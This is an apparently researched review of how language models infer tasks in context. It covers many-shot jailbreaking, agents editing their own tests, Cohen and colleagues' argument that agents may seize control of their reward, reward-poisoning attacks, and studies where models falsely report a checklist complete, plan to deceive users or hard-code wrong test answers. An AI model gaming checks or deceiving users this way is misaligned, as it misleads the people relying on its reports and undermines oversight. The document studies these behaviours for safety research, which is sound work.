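Suppose a harmful behaviour has a prior probability of one in a thousand, and each example of it in the prompt is five times as probable under that behaviour as under normal conduct. It then takes between four and five examples to make the behaviour more likely than not. If safety training cuts the prior to one in a million, it takes about nine. Each further thousandfold reduction adds only about four examples, and a prompt can hold hundreds. Attackers exploit this with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

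Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. According to the fitted formula, tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples its posterior probability still rose until it levelled off. They conclude that tuning changed how readily the model produced unsafe behaviour but not its knowledge of it.

Arora and colleagues took small transformers trained on GINC data and trained them further on only one of the five concepts. Small amounts of further training mainly changed the prior, while larger amounts also lowered the probabilities that the model gave to typical text from the other four concepts. Larger models needed more training before the prior shifted. Training instead on pairs of preferred and rejected text weakened what the model had learned about all five concepts, including the preferred one. Safety training can therefore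 do more than change a prior, and the finding for Llama 3.1 8B may not hold for models with much heavier safety training.

The formula's fit is only weak evidence that the models are Bayesian. On the GINC models, the Bayesian formula extrapolated best. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of the data, its average error on the rest was 4.9% of the mean value, against 6.2% for the next best, a power law. But on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters, it fitted about as well as three formulas without a Bayesian basis. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with the Bayesian view, but don't claim to have proved it. The division into prior and knowledge depends on the formula being right, but the researchers directly observed unsafe behaviour return after many examples.

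### Exploration without special training

Even a model with an accurate posterior has to explore to earn reward. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit with five arms, one that gave a reward 60% of the time and four that did so 40% of the time. The prompt described the problem and listed the results so far. In some versions, they added a hint to explore, replaced the list with each arm's number of pulls and average reward, or asked the model to reason before choosing.

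With only 100 pulls and 10 or 20 runs per prompt, the total reward was too noisy to compare the models. The researchers therefore counted the runs in which the model never chose the best arm in the second half. The table shows some of the results, with median reward on a scale from 0 (the expected reward for always choosing a worse arm) to 1 (the same for always choosing the best):

| Player | Never chose the best arm in the second half | Median reward |
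|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.47 |
| Greedy agent | 48% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, hint only | 70% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4, summary only | 60% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, reasoning only | 50% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, all three | 0% | 0.47 |

Only the combination of all three aids worked. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout. In some versions, GPT-4 kept trying the best arm but chose all five about equally often, so it hardly used what it had learned.

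Over 100 pulls, GPT-4's median reward with the basic prompt was higher than Thompson sampling's, even though half of its runs had stopped choosing the best arm. The runs that happened to settle on the best arm earned very high rewards. But over 500 pulls, the basic prompt earned far less than Thompson sampling, and more than 60% of its runs got stuck on a worse arm. Looking only at reward over 100 pulls could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that GPT-4 explored better.

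The summary's benefit, if real, would be a problem for the Bayesian account, because the summary is a sufficient statistic and replacing the full list with it shouldn't change a posterior sampler's choices. In a larger comparison with 200 pulls, GPT-4 got stuck in about one run out of 40 with all three aids, and in about five when it had the full list instead of the summary. This suggests GPT-4 had trouble extracting the counts from the list, but a difference of four runs could be due to chance.

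GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2023, so these failure rates can't be applied to current models. Even if a newer model explores well, testing whether the account applies to it would still require the comparisons of action probabilities described earlier.

### Running posterior sampling explicitly

Developers can also use language models to perform posterior sampling explicitly. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) divided the procedure among three prompted models. One draws a plausible task from a written description of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty. Another acts as if that task were the true one. After each episode, a third revises the description using the results. None of the prompts includes an instruction to explore, so any exploration comes from the sampling step.

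The system still depends on each of its parts working. Arumugam and Griffiths tested GPT-4o on the same five-armed bandit, with a prior stated in words that made every payout chance equally likely. The model kept correct counts without being told to, but it sampled poorly. Temperature controls how random the output is, and at the ordinary setting of 1, the sampled task often favoured the arm with the most successes so far, and many runs were close to greedy. At 1.2, an adjustment that an exact sampler wouldn't need, the system had lower regret than standard Thompson sampling over 100 pulls.

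A harder test used a river with three positions. Staying downstream earns 0.005 per step and reaching the upstream end earns 1, but each attempt to swim upstream succeeds only 35% of the time. The explicit system failed with GPT-4o and matched standard posterior sampling with the stronger o1-mini. Giving a model only its full history worked much less well. In about 60% of those runs, the model settled for the small reward, and switching to o1-mini made the results worse. In a longer river, the explicit system also failed, because the models planned poorly when outcomes were random.

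The system also explored better than the alternatives when it had to find a three-digit code or a five-letter word from feedback on each guess. DeepSeek-R1 improved every kind of agent on the word game, but the best of the other designs running on R1 did not significantly outperform this system running on the weaker GPT-4o. These results show that language models can carry out the steps of posterior sampling when prompted to, but not that they do so unprompted. In the river task, the same models did not behave like good posterior samplers when given only their history.

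An explicit posterior also makes a bad prior visible. Arumugam and Griffiths had the system solve customers' technical problems by asking questions and suggesting fixes, starting from GPT-4o's own list of likely causes. The true cause was sometimes missing from the list, and posterior sampling cannot add it. With this list, the system did no worse than the other agents, to within the precision of 20 runs. When the researchers ensured that the true cause was listed and had GPT-4o assign its probability, the system did far better than the others. This comparison favours the system, since the other agents got no such list. But a developer can read a written prior and add what is missing, which isn't possible with a prior that exists only in a network's weights.

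## What the account predicts when an exploit can raise the reward

In the tasks considered so far, more reward meant that the agent had done better, but real tasks don't guarantee this. The recorded reward is the number the agent receives, and the intended reward is the outcome that this number was meant to measure. An exploit is an action that raises the recorded reward without achieving the intended outcome. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, even though it lost every race.

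That agent learned its exploit through changes to its weights. A model with fixed weights could also find an exploit while working on a new task and observe that it raises the reward. Lee and colleagues' theorem about DPT doesn't cover this case explicitly. The predictions below are inferences from the definition of a posterior sampler, and no one cited here has proved or tested them.

### Prior, payoff and label

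Suppose that at each step a coding agent can either work on a program or edit the automatic check that tests it. Working on the program leads to a pass 60% of the time. Every pass gives a recorded reward of 1, but editing the check never produces a working program. In 1% of training tasks the check is unprotected, so an edit always leads to a pass. In the other tasks an edit leads to a pass only 2% of the time. The training label is the action with the higher recorded reward, so it is "edit" in the unprotected tasks and "work" in the rest.

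On the Bayesian account, the probability that the model edits the check equals its posterior probability that the task is one labelled "edit". Honest work passes equally often in both kinds of task, so the model learns which kind it faces only from edits. Each successful edit makes the odds that the check is unprotected 50 times higher (1/0.02), and a single failed edit rules out an unprotected check. The table shows how the probability of another edit depends on how common unprotected tasks were in training.

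| Successful edits in the context | 1 task in 100 | 1 task in 10,000 | No tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.93 | 0 |

The prediction therefore depends on the prior probability of tasks where the exploit is the trained response, how strongly a payoff favours those tasks over others, and which action the labels marked as correct in them. Making such tasks a hundred times rarer delays the exploit by only about one payoff. Weaker evidence delays it more. If edits also succeeded half the time in protected tasks, each payoff would only double the odds, and even with a prior of 1% the agent would need seven payoffs before it was more likely than not to edit again. If the prior is zero, payoffs never change an ideal model's choice.

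The agent must also find the exploit. In an unprotected task, a sampler with a prior of 0.01 tries editing the check with that probability at each step, so it finds the exploit in about 63% of 100-step runs. After the first rewarded edit, it takes three more steps on average to try again. With a prior of 0.0001, the sampler finds the exploit in about 1% of such runs, and the second attempt takes another 200 steps on average. A developer who tests the sampler with the lower prior in a few dozen of these runs will probably never see it edit the check, but about 100 of 10,000 such runs would include an edit.

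Whether a Bayes-optimal agent trained on the recorded reward tries an edit depends instead on the length of the task. A single attempt shows whether edits work, and a failed one loses little reward. The agent therefore tries an edit on its first step if the task is long enough for the expected gain to outweigh the risk, and otherwise never tries one. The task must have at least 147 steps if the prior is 0.01, and about 14,800 if it is 0.0001.

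### When training marked the exploit as wrong

The labels in the example come from the recorded reward. If a person had checked the programs and supplied the labels instead, every task would have been labeled "work", and an ideal DPT would never edit the check, no matter how often edits had raised the reward. The same evidence that the check is unprotected would have opposite effects on models trained with the two sets of labels.

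The effect is easier to see if the same action is sometimes legitimate. Suppose that in 10% of tasks the check is out of date and correcting it is part of the job. An edit then leads to a pass 70% of the time, and the label is "edit". In another 1% of tasks the check is unprotected and an edit always leads to a pass, but the label is "work". In the remaining 89% an edit leads to a pass 2% of the time, and the label is also "work". The model starts by editing with probability 0.10. This rises to 0.72 after one edit that leads to a pass and 0.83 after two, because the check is probably out of date. But legitimate edits fail 30% of the time, so after a long run of passes the check is more likely to be unprotected, and the model edits less. The probability of editing falls to 0.22 after ten passes in a row and is below 0.01 after 20.

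Training methods differ in which action they teach as correct. Reinforcement learning on the recorded reward trains the model to use an exploit in any training task where it discovers one. Algorithm Distillation copies a source algorithm, so if the source started using exploits as it learned, the distilled model should start at about the same stage of learning. Human demonstrations usually train the model to do the work honestly, but only in the tasks that the demonstrators faced.

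### An agent that maximises whatever it receives

An explicit learning algorithm that maximises recorded reward should take up any exploit it finds that earns more reward than the alternatives, even with no prior experience of such tasks. For example, a learner might use the value update that moves an estimate a fifth of the way towards each result, starting with estimates of 0.03 for editing and 0.60 for working. Successful edits then raise the editing estimate to 0.22, 0.38, 0.50 and just above 0.60, so the learner switches to editing after the fourth successful edit.

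With a prior of 0.01, a posterior sampler adopts the exploit sooner than this learner. A model that adopts an exploit after one payoff may therefore have seen similar exploits in training, and its speed isn't evidence that it contains a general reward maximiser. The two differ more clearly when the exploit was absent from training or the labels marked it as wrong, because a maximiser still adopts it after enough payoffs and a posterior sampler doesn't. A Bayes-optimal agent trained on recorded reward falls between them, since it maximises that reward but only through the kinds of exploit its prior includes.

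### When the agent can't tell what the reward measures

An agent might try to avoid exploits by treating the recorded reward only as evidence about the intended one. Everitt and colleagues studied how well this can work. They describe a task by a true (intended) reward for each state and a corruption function that turns it into the observed (recorded) reward. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

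Their first result is that no agent can guarantee a good outcome if nothing limits the corruption. For each task, there is a mirror task where a state with true reward x has true reward 1 − x instead, but the corruption keeps every observed reward the same. The agent can't tell the two tasks apart, so it behaves identically in both and loses in one whatever it gains in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest regret any agent could have. In the robot example, the false rewards might come from the shower or from an honest activity such as baking cakes, and the robot can't tell which from the rewards alone.

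The second result allows much less corruption. At most a few states give false readings, the agent can move freely, and most states have a fairly high true reward. Everitt and colleagues compare two Bayesian agents that plan for the best expected total under their prior. One maximises observed reward, and the other maximises true reward and uses the observations only as evidence. In the worst case, both lose on average

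1 − 1/n

per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, this is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The first agent settles in a state that reads 1 but may be worth almost nothing. The second can fail equally badly, because once it has seen every reading it settles on the state it considers most likely to be good, and there is a task with the same readings in which that state is the worst.

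This result is about the worst task. On average under the prior, no agent earns more true reward than the second agent, by definition. If exploits are as common in deployment as in training, and take the same forms, average true reward is the relevant measure. The theorem matters more when exploits in deployment are more common or take different forms, because inference from rewards can't correct that difference. The same choice between the two goals arises when labelling a DPT's training data. The DPT samples actions that maximise observed reward if the labels are based on recorded reward, and actions that maximise true reward if they are based on intended reward.

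A better remedy is to give the agent evidence about a state from outside that state, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, meaning that it distorts the readings taken there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. If the agent can instead read both rewards from each state, and the two sets of readings agree, they must be true, since otherwise both states would be corrupt. More generally, the agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number that can be corrupt. In the second case, most of the readings are always correct.

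For the coding agent, an independent review of an earlier program would be evidence of this kind. In the example where some edits are legitimate, the model would edit again with probability 0.77 after three successful edits. If a reviewer who flags 90% of exploits and 5% of legitimate edits flags one of the three, the probability falls to 0.16. Everitt and colleagues also studied quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among high-scoring actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one. This helps when good actions greatly outnumber exploits.

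### Could the reward itself be the goal?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent may learn the wrong goal even if every reward so far has been accurate. Their idealised agent learns its goal from its observations. When people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them. No observation can refute this conclusion, which gives the agent a reason to take control of how its rewards are produced.

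One hypothesis is that the agent receives reward when the program works, and another is that it receives reward whenever the check reports a pass. As long as the check is accurate, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so under Bayes' rule the results don't change the agent's initial odds between them. If the agent then edits the check so that a broken program passes, and receives a reward, only the second hypothesis predicted that reward. The argument therefore holds only if the agent doesn't start with too strong a preference for the first hypothesis and finds it worthwhile to try an action for which the two predict different rewards.

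This idealised agent learns about the goal only from what it observes, whereas labels or rewards during training have already shaped how a trained in-context learner responds to each kind of task. If those labels favoured honest work even in unprotected tasks, finding out that the check is unprotected doesn't make editing the check more attractive. It can do so if training used only the recorded reward.

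The argument of Cohen and colleagues rests on six assumptions. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent will generate hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human. Some critics object that such an agent won't form hypotheses about where reward comes from because it won't be trying to maximise reward. Cohen answers them in an essay defending the paper, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, by asking them to imagine an agent that repeatedly enters unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. The critics reply that it could start, as people do, with expectations about what counts as success in a game and adjust them. Cohen argues that such an agent is still deliberately optimising reward, because it takes reward as evidence of success, works out what produces it and then pursues success.

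This is close to the difference between task inference and explicit reward maximisation. Cohen is right that the two behave alike in games whose rewards come from sources the agent considers possible. They differ when the score rises for a reason outside the agent's prior, such as a bug in the scoreboard. An agent that can only recognise the usual forms of success would treat the increase as noise. Cohen replies that an agent must consider all sources of reward to be good at earning reward in general. This is more convincing for an agent that must succeed in almost any environment than for one trained on a limited range of tasks. Cohen also concedes that an agent could play superhuman chess while trying only to win, not to maximise reward.

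The essay gives a 10% chance that the first assumption fails for at least 5% of extremely advanced agents, which Cohen describes as biased towards optimism. The 35% in its title depends heavily on guesses about whether laws and institutions would stop people from building dangerous agents, so it isn't evidence about how agents infer their goals.

### Training on corrupted rewards

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) uses DPT to test directly whether a model can learn to discount misleading rewards. The experiment used five-armed bandits like those of Lee and colleagues. On a random 40% of steps, an attacker added a fixed amount to the reward, different for each arm. The attacker was trained to choose the amounts that most reduced the agent's true reward, with a penalty if they became too large overall. The agent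 saw only the altered rewards.

The researchers then trained DPT further on contexts with altered rewards, while the attackers kept adapting to DPT. The label was always the arm with the highest true mean reward. The table shows regret after 500 steps, measured in true reward. Pulling arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Agent | No attack | Attack designed for that agent |
|---|---|---|
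| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| UCB adapted to resist corruption | 15.8 | 82.5 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| DPT trained on corrupted contexts | 13.0 | 24.2 |

Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the retrained model works like a posterior sampler with a "corrected" posterior, which accounts for the attacker. Suppose an arm's mean reward is either 0.8 or 0.4, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the agent observes a reward of −0.7. If the agent's inference treats rewards as genuine, this observation favours the lower mean by more than 300 to one. If its inference accounts for an attacker who subtracts 1.5 from this arm's rewards on 40% of steps, the same observation favours the higher mean by about 2.4 to one.

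This is what the account predicts for honest labels and a prior that includes corruption, and the details mostly fit. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the labels with the second-best arm, regret under attack rose to 41.2, as one would expect from a model that reproduces the errors in its labels. A model trained against fixed attacks had a regret of 88.1 when a new attacker could adjust to the agent's behaviour during the task, little better than the original DPT's 97.9. Training against such attackers reduced that regret to 37.1 but raised regret without an attack to 21.3. A model trained with an attacker budget of 1 did cope with stronger fixed attacks, with a regret of 28.5 when the budget was 3. These results are consistent with the account, but they mean developers can't infer the model's prior from a list of the attacks it trained on.

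The retrained model had no advantage when the amounts added to the arms were random. Its regret was 38.7, against 37.2 for DPT and 34.2 for Thompson sampling. One possible reason is that an attacker who knows the task lowers the rewards of good arms and raises those of bad ones, so a model that detects the tampering can infer which arms the attacker wants it to avoid. On linear bandits, the retrained model's regret was slightly lower under attack (2.5) than without one (3.9), although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Part of the robustness may therefore come from inferring what the attacker wants, which wouldn't help against an accidental fault in the reward.

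In these experiments, an adversary alters the rewards, and the agent has no action that changes how they are recorded. An arm with an inflated reward resembles an exploit because it yields a high reward without being a good choice, and the model learns to avoid it. The results show that a model can learn from its training tasks to treat some rewards as unreliable, but not what it would do if it could tamper with them itself.

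### Language models that see their own reward

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini on tasks where an exploit could raise the reward. The prompt told the models that they were in reinforcement learning training. In one task, the user asked the model to confirm that everyone had finished a checklist before an expensive experiment, but some of the model's own items were not done. An honest report earned −1, and a false claim that the list was complete earned 1. After each low reward, the researchers showed the model its score, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again with its earlier attempts, scores and reflections still in context.

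With single attempts, GPT-4o-mini never cheated on the harder version of this task in 10,240 trials. GPT-4o cheated in 0.2% of 1,024 trials and o1-mini in 1.1% of 256. With repeated attempts and reflection, the share of runs with a successful exploit ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 97% for the model that cheated most. More attempts alone don't explain the increase. GPT-4o-mini's single-attempt result suggests a true rate of at most about 0.03% per attempt, and at that rate ten independent attempts would succeed in only 0.3% of runs. Without further training, the models never edited their own reward function, even after reflection.

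Task inference could produce such an increase, but not in the way the coding example implies. Each run ended at the first success, so the models never saw the exploit rewarded before they used it. Their evidence was that honest reports kept earning low rewards. Suppose an honest report earns a low reward 10% of the time in ordinary tasks and every time in tasks that reward cheating. Each low reward for an honest report then multiplies the odds that the task rewards cheating by ten, and three in a row raise the probability from 0.002 to 0.67.

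An explicit reward maximiser would also abandon an action that kept earning −1, so the increase is consistent with both explanations. The model's written reasoning is at least as plausible an explanation for the increase. In one example, a model already partly trained on gameable tasks honestly reported that the checklist was incomplete, then wrote a plan to deceive the user and followed it on the next attempt. Once such a plan is in the context, a text predictor is likely to continue with it, whatever it has inferred from the rewards. McKee-Reid and colleagues compared single attempts with runs that added rewards, reflection and further attempts all at once, so we can't tell from their results which addition mattered.

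They also trained GPT-4o-mini on successful exploits from four tasks, ordered from flattery to falsifying the checklist. In two of three training runs that used examples collected through reflection, the trained model later edited its reward function in a single attempt, though rarely. It never did so after training on examples collected from single attempts. This fits the idea that training makes an exploit the expected response in a wider range of tasks, but the comparison is weak because two of the three runs with single attempts produced too few examples to complete the training.

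### Tests with the wrong answers

A model can also pursue a misleading reward without trying to cheat. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write a program, see one failing test and revise the program, up to eight times. In 184 problems, they swapped the expected answers of two of the tests the models could be shown. Hidden tests with correct answers measured whether the program worked. The models couldn't change any tests, so they could pass a wrong one only by making their program worse.

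GPT-5 solved 82.4% of the problems on its first attempt and 78.1% after eight revisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68.9% to 51.2%, although it kept improving on the original problems, whose tests were correct. The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the harmful revisions into types, and it agreed with their own labels in 47 of 50 cases. For most models, the most common type was solving a different problem from the one described. The models often concluded that they had misread the problem and changed their interpretation to fit the test.

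Task inference would produce this if wrong tests were almost absent from training. Suppose a model is 95% sure of its interpretation, a wrong interpretation would fail the test half the time, and the model expects only one test in 1,000 to be wrong. After a failure, its confidence in the interpretation falls to 4%. If it instead expects a third of the tests in such cases to be wrong, its confidence falls only to 93%. Both inferences are sound, but the expectation of one wrong test in 1,000 doesn't fit the experiment.

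The training results support this explanation. When Chen, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to revise programs using correct feedback, the number of harmful revisions rose from 229 to 855. This rise may partly reflect better programming, because they counted a revision as harmful only if the new program also passed all the correct public tests. The number fell to 85 when they added contexts with wrong feedback, which made up about a third of the training set, and still based the reward on correct hidden tests. The same method made DPT resistant to attacks. Over eight revisions, the model's success rate on the altered problems fell from 47.0% to 41.4% without the extra contexts and rose from 47.7% to 50.5% with them.

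On problems with correct tests, the model still improved from 47.9% to 58.5% over eight revisions, so it had not simply learned to ignore feedback. On a separate benchmark, however, its final score was slightly lower than that of the model trained without wrong feedback. For R1-Distill 8B, the second model trained, the extra contexts reduced harmful revisions only from 196 to 119.

Other details fit task inference less well. GPT-5's success rate dropped to 71.4% after the first revision, recovered to 79.7% after the second and dropped again to 73.4% after the third. According to Chen, Chen and colleagues, it tended to satisfy the latest test without enough regard for earlier ones. A posterior based on the whole context would not fluctuate like this, but an update that gives too much weight to recent results could. About half of Qwen3 8B's 855 harmful revisions hard-coded the wrong answer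 for one input. This looks like an attempt to pass the test by any means, but it could also be a hedge, since a special case leaves the program unchanged for every other input. The models also wrote long chains of reasoning before each revision, and the experiment didn't separate that reasoning from whatever the networks had already inferred.

All these language models date from 2024 or 2025, so their rates of cheating and error can't be applied to current models. Even current rates wouldn't show which of the three explanations is right, because each allows both high and low rates. The explanations differ in how the rate should change with training and evidence.

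### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could turn the coding example into an experiment by training three copies of a model on the same tasks, varying only the share of tasks with unprotected checks. The share would be zero for one copy, one in 10,000 for another and one in 100 for the third. They would then give all the copies identical contexts with zero to four successful edits and measure the probability of another edit. They should choose the edits in these contexts at random, as in the training contexts, so that the model doesn't treat them as evidence from someone who knows the task.

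For a posterior sampler, the log odds of editing rise linearly with the number of rewarded edits. The slope is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is 3.9 when edits succeed 2% of the time in protected tasks. Raising the share of unprotected training tasks from one in 10,000 to one in 100 should raise the line by 4.6 without changing its slope. For another set of copies, trained on tasks where edits succeed 20% of the time despite protection, the slope should fall to 1.6. A reward maximiser would respond mainly to how much reward the edits earn, so all the copies should behave almost alike once they have seen the same rewards.

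Further copies of the model could learn from labels that mark honest work as correct in the unprotected tasks. Seeing more rewarded edits should then leave a posterior sampler's choices unchanged or, if some edits are legitimate, eventually make it edit less. A maximiser of recorded reward should edit more. This comparison is the most useful one for someone worried about exploits because the two explanations predict different responses to the same evidence.

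| Change in the experiment | Task inference | Maximising recorded reward | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable tasks more common in training | Takes up the exploit after fewer payoffs | Little change | Depends on what the model writes |
| Honest labels in exploitable tasks | Avoids recognised exploits | Takes up exploits that pay | Depends on what the model writes |
| Same rewards, but no written reasoning | Little change | Little change | Exploits become much rarer |

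For models that reason in writing, the experiment also needs to separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the written reflections. One group of runs would show the model its past rewards but not let it write reflections. Another would include reflections from an earlier run but hide the rewards. A third would pair the real rewards with reflections from a run on an unrelated task. If exploits appear only when the context contains a written plan, they depend mainly on the plan, although the model may still have inferred the task while writing it.

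Nobody can set a language model's prior on exploitable tasks to zero, because ordinary text already contains many stories of people cheating on tests. Researchers can still train copies of the model further on transcripts with different known shares of exploitable tasks, then compare the copies. They can predict the difference between two copies without knowing the original prior, as long as the further training changes only the prior and not what the model does in each task. They can check this in contexts that leave no doubt about the task. If the copies behave differently there, the training has changed more than the prior.
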